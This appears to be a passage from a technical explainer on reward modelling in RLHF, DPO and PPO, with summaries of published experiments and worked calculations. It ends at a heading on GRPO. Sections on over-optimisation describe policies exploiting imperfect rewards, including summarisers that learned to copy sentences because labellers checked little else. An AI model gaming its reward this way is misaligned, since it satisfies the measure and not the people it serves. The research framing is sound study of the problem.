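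Adding 10 to the scores of both outputs in a comparison leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward. This is harmless because the optimal policy doesn't depend on that level either. Comparisons do determine the size of the differences between scores. A gap of one point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring output.

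For language models, the estimator is usually a language model itself. In the standard design, which Lambert describes, an added small linear layer converts the model's internal representation of the last token into a single score. Engineers usually train the estimator for only one pass through the data because it overfits easily. Ziegler and colleagues used much the same design but showed labellers four outputs at a time, so that they had to read each prompt only once. Their loss therefore uses an output's share of the total strength of four outputs instead of two.

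### Why a frozen estimator needs the penalty

Uehara and colleagues state the guarantee for regression as follows. With high probability, the mean squared error on the distribution that supplied the labelled examples is at most of order

√( Cap(F) / n ),

where n is the number of labels and Cap(F) measures the capacity of F, the set of functions that the network can represent. Quadrupling the number of labels halves this bound.

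The guarantee holds because the training error is a sample average of the error we care about, so the two are close when there are enough samples. It does not cover outputs that the distribution never produces. Two estimators can agree on every labelled example and still give those outputs completely different scores, and no amount of data from the same distribution would show which was right.

The KL penalty carries part of the guarantee over to the policy. Suppose that the labelled examples came from the reference model and that the squared error on any single output is at most B. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small, then gives

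E_p[(r(x) − g(x))²] ≤ E_ref[(r(x) − g(x))²] + B √( KL(p || p_ref) / 2 ).

The first stage of training controls the first term on the right, because better data and a better fit reduce the estimator's error on the reference model's outputs. The penalty controls the second term. Freezing the estimator fixes the first term, so the only way to tighten the bound after that is to keep the policy closer to the reference.

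The bound can be loose. In the four-output example at β = 1, it allows a mean squared error of about 28, while the actual error is 12.7. It is also of little use when B is very large, because one badly overrated output can then do great damage even if the policy rarely produces it. The bound also assumes that the labels describe the reference's outputs. If they describe another model's outputs, the penalty can keep the policy close to a reference on which the estimator was never accurate.

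### What separate training makes easier

Freezing the estimator keeps the objective J(p) and its optimum p∗ the same throughout fine-tuning, so a lasting rise in the average score means that the policy has changed. If the estimator were changing too, the score could rise only because the estimator had started giving the same outputs higher scores.

Training the estimator first also reduces the number of human labels needed. In experiments on the style of story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues trained policies on 2 million samples using an estimator fitted to only 5,000 human choices, or 400 samples per choice. Using 10,000 or 20,000 choices made little difference, and results got worse only below 5,000. In a simulation where a sentiment classifier replaced the human labeller, 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons produced nearly as much reward as training directly on the classifier's scores.

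In 77% of cases, however, labellers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human choices to the one trained on that classifier. A small number of labels for the task itself worked better than a ready-made score for something similar.

Because a trained estimator is a neural network, it can also supply gradients where the genuine reward, such as a person's opinion or a laboratory test, has none. For images and other continuous outputs, these gradients show how to change an output to raise its score, and training can pass them back to the generator, as Uehara and colleagues' control method does. This is less useful for text, because tokens are discrete and policy gradient methods need only the score.

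Training the reward estimator first lets engineers test it before using any compute on fine-tuning. They set aside some labelled pairs and count how often the estimator ranks them correctly. A perfect score is unrealistic because people disagree. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%, and they agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of sentiment choices and 46% of summaries. A more serious limitation is that a test on pairs from the original distribution can't reveal errors on the outputs the policy will produce later.

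Such errors are the main drawback of freezing the estimator, which becomes out of date as the policy changes. The KL penalty limits these errors by keeping the policy near the labelled data, and collecting new labels extends the data to cover the policy's current outputs.

### How closely does this match RLHF?

RLHF is the best-known example of the two-stage scheme, but the same steps apply when the labels come from a laboratory. The table compares RLHF for a language model with fine-tuning a diffusion model to design DNA sequences.

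| Step | RLHF | DNA design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (reference) | Language model fine-tuned on example answers | Diffusion model trained on known sequences |
| Collect labels | People choose between answers to the same prompt | Instruments measure how strongly each sequence binds |
| Fit the estimator | Bradley–Terry loss | Squared error |
| Fine-tune the policy | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Reinforcement learning or direct gradients, with a KL penalty |

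The biggest difference is what the labels measure. If the goal is strong binding, a binding measurement captures the true reward directly, though with noise, so more measurements bring the estimator closer to that reward. A hired labeller's quick choice may differ from the judgement they would reach after careful thought. Training on more of these choices makes the estimator better at predicting quick choices, including any shortcuts the labellers take.

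Measurements also fix the level and scale of the reward, which makes β easier to interpret. It is the gain in binding strength needed to justify one nat of divergence. When the reward is learned from preferences, its scale depends on how consistently people choose and on any later normalisation.

The source of the labelled data can also differ. In RLHF, engineers can ask people to judge the reference model's own answers. A laboratory dataset may already exist, and its sequences may not resemble the generator's output. Extending it requires making and testing new molecules rather than sending labellers more questions, as in RLHF.

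### Should people label once or throughout training?

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared offline and online training of the reward estimator on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, keeping the KL penalty in both. In the offline version, people judged only samples from the reference model, and the estimator stayed frozen during fine-tuning. In the online version, people also judged samples from the policy as it changed, and fine-tuning paused whenever labelling fell behind schedule. The team retrained the estimator 19 times after the initial fit, each time starting from the reference model and using all the labels collected so far.

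| Task | Labels per version | Labellers preferred online | Labellers preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive story continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive story continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Online labelling made no real difference to style but seemed to help with summaries. (The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for Reddit.) Offline summaries were also often inaccurate. OpenAI likewise said when announcing the work that summarisation needed online data collection.

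One plausible explanation is that cheerful writing is easy to recognise whichever model produced it, so labels on the reference model's text remain useful as the policy changes. Summaries can be wrong in many ways, and a changing policy may start to make mistakes that were rare in the labelled samples. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may have needed very little data.

The online version's advantage for summaries is less certain than the table makes it look. It led by about 3 points on news but only 0.1 on Reddit, as measured by ROUGE, an automatic score of overlap with a human-written summary. Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs varied considerably and that the gap on news could be mostly noise. On Reddit, their model trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 in only 40% of comparisons, which is hard to explain except by noise.

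Collecting fresh labels also did not fix a weakness in the labels themselves. The online models became what the team called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit and 84% on news. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but it is also easy to check for, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for little else. If so, the estimator learned the labellers' preferences correctly, but those preferences were a poor measure of summary quality.

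Labelling during training made such problems harder to catch. By the time the team identified a careless worker, some of that worker's answers could already have influenced the estimator. The software was also much more complicated, and a fault in labelling, estimator training or fine-tuning could stop the whole run. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches: label a set of samples, train and freeze the estimator, fine-tune the policy, then label samples from the new policy and repeat. Within each round, the policy still has a fixed target and the estimator can still be tested on held-out labels. The new labels limit how out of date the estimator can become.

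According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), how to get the most from either approach was still an open research question. In theory, the learner should be pessimistic when the data are fixed, marking down outputs whose scores are uncertain, and optimistic when new labels are available, trying uncertain outputs to learn about them. Both principles are difficult to apply to a large language model.

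### Updating the estimator alongside an image generator

Repeated labelling is much easier when a program supplies the labels. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) first trains an estimator, then alternates between updating it and updating the generator. The generators are compressed diffusion models, which produce an image in one or two steps instead of dozens.

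Policy gradients work badly on these two-step models. The second step is deterministic, so it has no probability to differentiate, and the update covers only the first step. Random noise enters only once after the starting point, which leaves little variety to learn from. Small changes in the input to the second step can also change the final image greatly, which makes the gradient estimates very noisy.

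Jia and colleagues therefore needed a differentiable reward, but some of the rewards they wanted to use had no gradient. One such reward was based on a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers about whether the objects in the prompt appear in the picture with the right attributes. They trained a surrogate, a neural network that approximates the target reward. It is built on part of a pretrained diffusion model and scores the compressed representation in which the generator works, so training doesn't require gradients through the decoder that turns this representation into pixels.

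The method, called LaSRO, works as follows:

1. Generate one-step and two-step images for a prompt and score them with the target reward.
2. Pick a better and a worse image from each group, and train the surrogate on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Repeat over many prompts until the surrogate is reliable.
3. Update the generator using the gradient of the surrogate's score.
4. Score the generator's new images with the target reward, update the surrogate on the new pairs, and return to step 3.

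The balance between steps 3 and 4 depends on the reward. For Image Reward, a network trained to predict human ratings of images, each generator update was followed by one surrogate update. For the yes-or-no questions, 20 surrogate updates followed every 10 generator updates.

LaSRO uses the loss originally used to compress the model as its regulariser, calculated on 700,000 prompt-image pairs, instead of an explicit KL term. Jia and colleagues argue that this loss in effect penalises a large KL divergence from the reference.

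On prompts from outside the training collection, LaSRO raised the average Image Reward of two-step images from 0.781 to 0.998, while three competing methods, including a version of DDPO, reached only 0.82 to 0.84. LaSRO also raised the one-step score from 0.609 to 0.946. On SDXL-Turbo, another fast generator, it raised the two-step score from 0.839 to 0.957. That run had no compression loss to limit how far the model drifted, so the team relied on a very low learning rate.

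These scores come from Image Reward, which the method was maximising and which is itself an estimate of what people like. Step 4 keeps the surrogate close to Image Reward but can't correct Image Reward's mistakes. As a partial safeguard, Jia and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by how closely its images resembled a curated set of real examples. They observed a trade-off between that resemblance and the reward when they optimised aggressively.

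They also report that tests of individual components supported updating the surrogate over freezing it. More surprisingly, the surrogate worked better than Image Reward's own gradients, even though it only imitated Image Reward. They attribute this partly to the surrogate's robustness to noise in the target reward.

### Why an accurate estimator can train a policy slowly

Similarly, in Ziegler and colleagues' simulation with the sentiment classifier, a policy sometimes improved faster early in training with the learned estimator than with the classifier the estimator was imitating. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation for how an imperfect reward can lead to faster improvement.

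Engineers usually judge a reward estimator by its accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, but training depends on them. Let m be the policy's average score on a prompt. With m as the baseline, the gradient of the average reward is

∇E_p[r(x)] = E_p[ (r(x) − m) ∇log p(x) ],

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its length is at most

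√Var_p[r(x)] × √E_p[ ‖∇log p(x)‖² ].

The first factor is the standard deviation of the scores across the policy's own outputs. If the estimator gives all of the policy's usual outputs nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if the estimator ranks them perfectly. The penalty adds nothing to the gradient at the start, because the policy is still identical to the reference and their KL divergence is therefore at its minimum.

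Suppose an estimator scores a policy's usual answers between 0.50 and 0.51 and scores gibberish at 0. It may rank every pair correctly, but nearly all of its range separates the usual answers from gibberish, which the policy rarely produces. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would widen the differences among the usual answers, but it would also widen the gap to gibberish and have the same effect on the optimum as dividing the KL coefficient β by 100.

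Razin and colleagues prove that when the reward variance is low, a gradient that starts small doesn't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are also small. The time needed to raise any reward, including the true one, by a given amount is at least of order Var^(−1/3), where Var is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

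There is also a proof that, for any starting policy, training on some perfectly accurate reward estimators improves the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training on some almost entirely inaccurate ones improves it quickly. An inaccurate estimator can do this by giving one good output a very high score, even if it ranks nearly everything else wrongly. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every output. It shows that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee fast improvement, but not that accurate estimators are usually slow.

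Razin and colleagues tested the idea on a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the genuine reward. They trained five estimators on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training prompts had answers from the policy's starting model. The remaining prompts had existing answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth reward by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on the same scale.

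| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Estimator, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Estimator, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Estimator, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Estimator, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
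| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The policy was trained on each reward with RLOO for six passes through the prompts, with three runs per reward. The reward with perfect accuracy and small gaps improved the genuine reward much more slowly than less accurate estimators did. During the first couple of passes, training on a learned estimator improved the genuine reward more than training on ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in genuine reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both sets of answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, so their exact values are not very informative.

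High variance helped mainly by speeding up training. With longer training, the genuine reward levelled off sooner under the learned estimators and could fall. Training with more accurate rewards typically reached a given level of genuine reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting model, so accuracy still matters a great deal when divergence is penalised.

The table also shows that a held-out test can mislead. Among the five learned estimators, the one trained entirely on UltraFeedback answers was the most accurate on that dataset but the least accurate on the starting model's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that estimators with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation, so choosing between the five by accuracy on UltraFeedback would have meant picking the wrong one. This supports labelling the reference model's own outputs in step 1, even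 when a large preference dataset already exists.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four publicly available reward models, and no reward model was best for all of them. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the genuine reward did not rise correspondingly.

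## Can the separate reward stage be skipped?

A separate reward estimator takes compute to train, and its mistakes carry over to the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no such estimator because it trains the policy directly on people's choices. It rearranges the formula for the tilted distribution to express the reward in terms of the policy.

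### How DPO removes the estimator

The tilted distribution is the best policy for a given reward. If we solve the same formula for the reward, we find the reward for which a given policy would be best. Taking logarithms of p∗(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z and rearranging gives

r(x) = β log( p∗(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β log Z.

Nobody can compute Z in practice, but the Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β log Z cancels from that difference:

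r(x) − r(y) = β log( p∗(x) / p_ref(x) ) − β log( p∗(y) / p_ref(y) ).

DPO replaces p∗ with p, the policy being trained, and inserts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss. For a preferred answer x and a rejected answer y, the loss is

−log σ( β log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) − β log( p(y) / p_ref(y) ) ).

Every term is easy to compute by running the policy and the reference on the two texts and summing their token log-probabilities. The estimated reward is β log( p(x)/p_ref(x) ), which papers call the implicit reward.

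At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted probability that people prefer x to y is 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of x and halves that of y, the implicit rewards differ by 0.14 and the predicted probability rises only to 0.53. A predicted probability of 0.73 requires a reward difference of 1. The two log-ratios must then differ by 10 nats, which means x must become about 22,000 times more probable relative to y than it was under the reference.

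DPO therefore needs no separate reward estimator, no samples from the policy during training and no reinforcement learning. It keeps the reference model and β but doesn't calculate a KL term. Here β determines how far the policy's probabilities must move from the reference model's to account for people's choices, and a smaller β still means a larger move.

The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out that a real network has a limited number of parameters and can represent only some distributions.

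### Why a reward model should not help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that developers of the most capable models almost always used the two-stage procedure, which trains a reward model first, and that several earlier comparisons also favoured it. This is surprising if DPO reaches the same optimum with less work, since there would then seem to be little reason to train a reward model.

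This is puzzling because everything a reward model learns comes from the preference data or from the pretrained model it starts from, and DPO has access to both. Unlike online labelling, scoring new samples with the reward model adds no human judgement.

Swamy and colleagues make the puzzle precise with two theorems. Any policy p defines a reward function, log p(x), and Theorem 2.2 assumes that the reward functions available in the first stage are exactly those defined by the available policies. It also assumes exact optimisation, leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1. Under these assumptions, direct training and the two-stage procedure have the same optima.

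The proof is short. Let p̂ be the policy for which log p̂(x), used as the reward, makes the observed choices most probable. Direct training finds p̂. The first stage of the two-stage procedure searches the same functions with the same loss, so it finds the reward log p̂(x). The second stage then maximises

E_p[log p̂(x)] + H(p) = −KL(p || p̂),

which is highest when p = p̂. The result holds for any preference dataset, however small or unrepresentative. (If several policies fit the data equally well, the two procedures share the whole set.)

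Theorem 2.3 restores the reference model and shows that DPO and KL-regularised RLHF have the same optima at β = 1. This requires the further assumption that the network can represent the policies that best fit the data, both with and without the reference in the loss. The optimum is now proportional to p_ref(x) exp(r(x)), and a limited network may be unable to represent that product even if it can represent the reference and the reward separately.

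### A controlled comparison on summaries

To find out where the theory departs from practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using offline and online DPO. Both methods used the DPO loss, so the choice of algorithm could not explain any difference between them. For offline DPO, they trained the policy on human choices. For online DPO, they first trained a reward model on the same choices, starting from the same model and adding only a linear layer. They then drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model and used the best and worst as a new training pair. They sampled only once, at the start of training, so the data were on-policy only then.

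GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries on 600 prompts. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
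| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO trained from the starting model beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes, with the same number of training steps. With 600 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the advantage is probably real, but small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

Online DPO's advantage does not seem to come from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences. It still did better when Swamy and colleagues measured the training objective itself, which combines fit to the preference data with closeness to the reference. Razin and colleagues found that the spread of a reward model's scores affects how fast a policy learns, but this cannot explain the advantage because online DPO used only the ranking.

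### Testing the rival explanations

One explanation is that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that the labels on these samples add no new information, because they come from a reward model trained on the original data. In principle, one could even compute the best policy from the reward model without drawing any samples. New information therefore can't be the cause, but a training algorithm may still make better use of the same information when it comes as the policy's own outputs.

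They also considered whether extra samples make the optimisation easier, as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even when the solution is already determined. If so, nearly tripling the prompts for online DPO should have helped, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

Perhaps reward models are better at learning from varied data, such as the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many models. To test this, the team built a narrower dataset from the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, and online DPO starting from the offline DPO model reached 65.2%, so the reward model still helped. Online DPO from the starting model reached only 58.8%, and its lead over offline DPO shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. This suggests that some of the original advantage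 came from training on the model's own summaries instead of other models' summaries. The labeller also changed from humans to GPT-4o, so the two leads are not fully comparable.

Another possibility is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference. A reverse KL penalty is averaged over the policy's own samples, whereas offline DPO uses only outputs in the dataset. DPO can therefore control the policy reliably only if the dataset covers whatever the policy might produce. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) derives error bounds consistent with this explanation for a simple class of policies. The bound for DPO depends on how well the data cover every policy in the class, while the bound for two-stage training that lowers uncertain reward estimates depends on how well they cover a single good policy. These are upper limits on the error,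 so they don't prove that DPO does badly when coverage is poor.

Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains everything. In earlier work, adding an explicit reverse KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it, and some methods with no reference model perform well. They also point out that both their methods used the same regulariser. That last argument is weak, because the same formula can constrain a policy much better when the training pairs are the policy's own outputs.

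Finally, reward models may generalise better. Here the tests found a real difference. The team compared an ordinary reward model with DPO's implicit reward and with an implicit reward that leaves out the reference. The table shows the likelihood each gave to people's choices on held-out pairs. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Reward | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
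| Implicit reward without the reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries. But all three started from the same model and used the same data, so this result needs explaining.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an output is often easier to learn than producing one. In their maze example, judging a path requires checking only that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas finding a path requires knowing which way to turn at every point.

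For language models, the tilted distribution shows why. If the text so far is s, the optimal probability of the next token t is proportional to

p_ref(t | s) × E_ref[ exp(r(x)/β) | s, t ],

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference might finish the text after t. A reward model scores only the finished text. The policy has to reflect this average for every possible next token, including the first, long before it is clear how the text will end. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, also point out that this mixes the reward with the reference's behaviour, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Reinforcement learning works out the policy from the reward by computation, but DPO has to learn it from labelled pairs.

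Theorem 2.2 still seems to apply, since the two procedures search equally large sets of functions. Swamy and colleagues therefore add the premise that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network could represent both. The first stage then tends to find a simple reward, and the second returns a policy that is optimal for it. A further theorem shows that this is equivalent to fitting the preference data while considering only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided the network can represent them. Direct training has no obvious way to impose that restriction.

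If they are right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases with the smaller model:

- For two-word summaries, there is hardly any text left to plan for after the first word. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it only to 23.2%.
- In the other test, the reward was the ROUGE-L overlap with a hidden human-written summary. Judging accurately then requires knowing the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further round of online DPO scored 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358.

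They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing among the policy's summaries as one of the same size, and that a larger one didn't help. This suggests that the reward for summaries is fairly simple.

The ROUGE-L result could have another explanation. A reward model without access to the hidden summary will predict the score poorly, and training on poor predictions would not help, no matter how hard the writing was. The two-word test avoids this problem, but it is a single task.

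The explanation also predicts no advantage with unlimited preference data, because enough comparisons would determine the best policy directly. Experiments have not yet confirmed this. When Swamy and colleagues varied the dataset size, the gap stayed roughly constant at 10 to 12 points, larger than the 6 points in the main comparison. They suggest that the available data fall far short of the amount needed to close the gap.

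### Direct methods over-optimise too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation occurs even without a separate estimator whose score can be exploited. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same Reddit task, using seven values of β and three direct methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) that differ in the shape of the loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

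As the KL divergence from the reference increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With a small β, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse while the divergence continued to grow. The team fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier RLHF experiments,

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL(p || p_ref),

and a and b are fitted constants. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the penalty strength.) The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The experiments therefore establish the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula.

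Rafailov and colleagues blame the training problem for leaving too much undetermined. Suppose the reference gives three answers, x, y and z, probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the dataset only shows that people prefer x to y. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and one with probabilities of 0.15, 0.03 and 0.82 both make x five times as likely as y, so their DPO loss is the same. Yet the second policy halves the reference probability of x, the preferred answer, and roughly doubles that of z, which nobody has judged. An explicit KL penalty would be larger for the second policy, whose divergence from the reference is 0.42 nats, compared with 0.15 for the first.

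The preferred answers became less probable during training. Because the reference model had usually already been trained on such answers, this decline approximately measures the forward KL from the reference to the policy. Summaries were better when the decline was moderate and worse when it was larger, so falling probabilities alone do not show that training has gone wrong.

If every comparison in the data favours x over y, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their implicit rewards grows, so β alone does not stop the policy from moving further from the reference. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that is lowest at a fixed gap. Policies trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference and over-optimised less, and the largest showed little or no over-optimisation. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately with all three methods.

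These failures are hard to spot during training. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Long answers are a known weakness of DPO, but penalising them did not prevent over-optimisation.

### When one of the models is too limited

The equivalence theorems assume that the reward model and the policy are equally capable. Shi and colleagues drop that assumption but still assume unlimited data and exact optimisation. They score each policy by the KL-regularised objective, using the true reward.

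| Can the reward model represent the genuine reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

With a good reward model and a limited policy, RLHF can find the best compromise available to that policy. DPO instead fits the policy to the labelled comparisons, and its result depends on which pairs people compared.

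Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers, U, V and W, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each the same probability, so its average reward is 1. The policy being trained has a single parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It can therefore make U more likely only by making V less likely. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between U and W. People tend to prefer U to W, so DPO raises θ. At β = 1, θ ends up near 1, which reduces the probability of V, the best answer, to 0.09 and the average reward to 0.85. RLHF with the correct reward would move θ to about −1, giving V a probability of about 0.66 and an average reward of 1.42. DPO would also have lowered θ if most of the comparisons had been between U and V.

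This failure occurs even with clean labels, plentiful data and good optimisation, but it depends on the policy being very limited. The policy here has one parameter and chooses among three answers, whereas a language model has billions of parameters.

Direct methods have the strongest case when the reward model is the weak part of the pipeline. Policy training can't use information that the reward model fails to represent, but DPO can still recover the optimum from the original choices. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper, where the reward model was fairly weak.

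They tested the pattern on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the genuine reward. To weaken the policy or the reward model, they froze some of its layers. RLHF did better with a perfect reward and a weakened policy, while online DPO did better with a weakened reward model and a full policy. When both were weakened, RLHF did worse than online DPO because the reward model was weaker than the policy. But online DPO received labels from the genuine reward on new samples, so these experiments do not show that DPO on a fixed dataset would do as well.

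With limited data, a separate reward model can have an advantage over DPO even when both the reward model and the policy are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, a reward model limited in how many features it may use has a squared error of order k log(d)/n. DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n is large enough, because the policy it has to learn depends on all the features. If d is 1,000 and k is 10, the first expression is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. However, finding the best small set of features is computationally hard. A practical method is only guaranteed an error of order √(k log(d)/n), which is too weak to prove an advantage over DPO at the sample sizes where the lower bound on DPO's error applies. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models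 predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

Some of DPO's weaknesses can be reduced without going back to two stages. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training answer, so that the policy alone doesn't have to account for every preference. A penalty restricts these corrections to changes in reward that would leave the RLHF solution approximately unchanged. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The comparison included two other direct methods but not two-stage RLHF, so it shows that direct training could be improved, but not that it matches two-stage training.

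## How is the penalty applied when fine-tuning a language model?

Reinforcement learning needs a value for the KL divergence, which DPO never calculates. The exact value is a sum over every possible response, so engineers estimate it from the responses that the policy samples during training. The two best-known algorithms, PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), use this estimate differently. Some common implementations follow the gradient of a different penalty from the one in the objective, or of no penalty at all.

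### One training step

With PPO, a training step usually goes as follows:

1. The policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch, one token at a time.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The policy and the reference each process the finished response once, which gives the probability that each model assigns to every token in it.
4. At every token, the code subtracts β times the log-ratio of the two probabilities. It adds the reward model's score at the last token.
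5. The algorithm updates the policy to make tokens with better-than-expected results more likely.

A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum:

log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) = Σ log( p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) / p_ref(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) ),

where xₜ is the t-th token and x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, including the prompt. Adding up the token penalties therefore gives the penalty for the whole response. The table shows this for a response of three tokens, with a score of 2 and β = 0.1.

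| Token | Policy probability | Reference probability | Log-ratio | Reward at this token | Total from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | −0.069 | 1.861 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.386 | −0.139 | 1.931 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.693 | 2.069 | 2.069 |

The policy assigns the whole response a probability of 0.04, and the reference assigns it 0.01. The log-ratio is log 4 = 1.386, which is also the sum of the fourth column. The third token receives a small bonus because its probability is lower under the policy than under the reference.

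The last column matters because a token can't affect what came before it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that leaving out earlier rewards changes the noise in the gradient but not its expected value. PPO also trains a value network, which predicts the total reward still to come from the text so far. The advantage is the actual total minus the predicted total, so it acts as a reward with a baseline subtracted. PPO often blends the actual total with the value network's later predictions, which reduces noise but adds bias when those predictions are wrong.

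### PPO's clipping and the KL penalty limit different things

PPO usually makes several updates with each batch of responses. Let w be the probability that the current policy gives a token, divided by the probability it had when the policy sampled it. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximises

min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where clip replaces values outside the range with the nearest end of it. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability by more than 20% earns nothing extra. If the advantage is negative, there is no further gain once the probability has fallen by 20%.

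Clipping compares the policy with the version that produced the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the frozen reference. Because the comparison for clipping resets with each batch, a token whose probability grows by 20% in each of 50 batches can become about 9,000 times more likely without clipping ever taking effect. The KL penalty does reflect that growth, which amounts to 9.1 nats. But it does little to stop a single bad update, because the resulting gain in reward may exceed the penalty.

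### How GRPO differs

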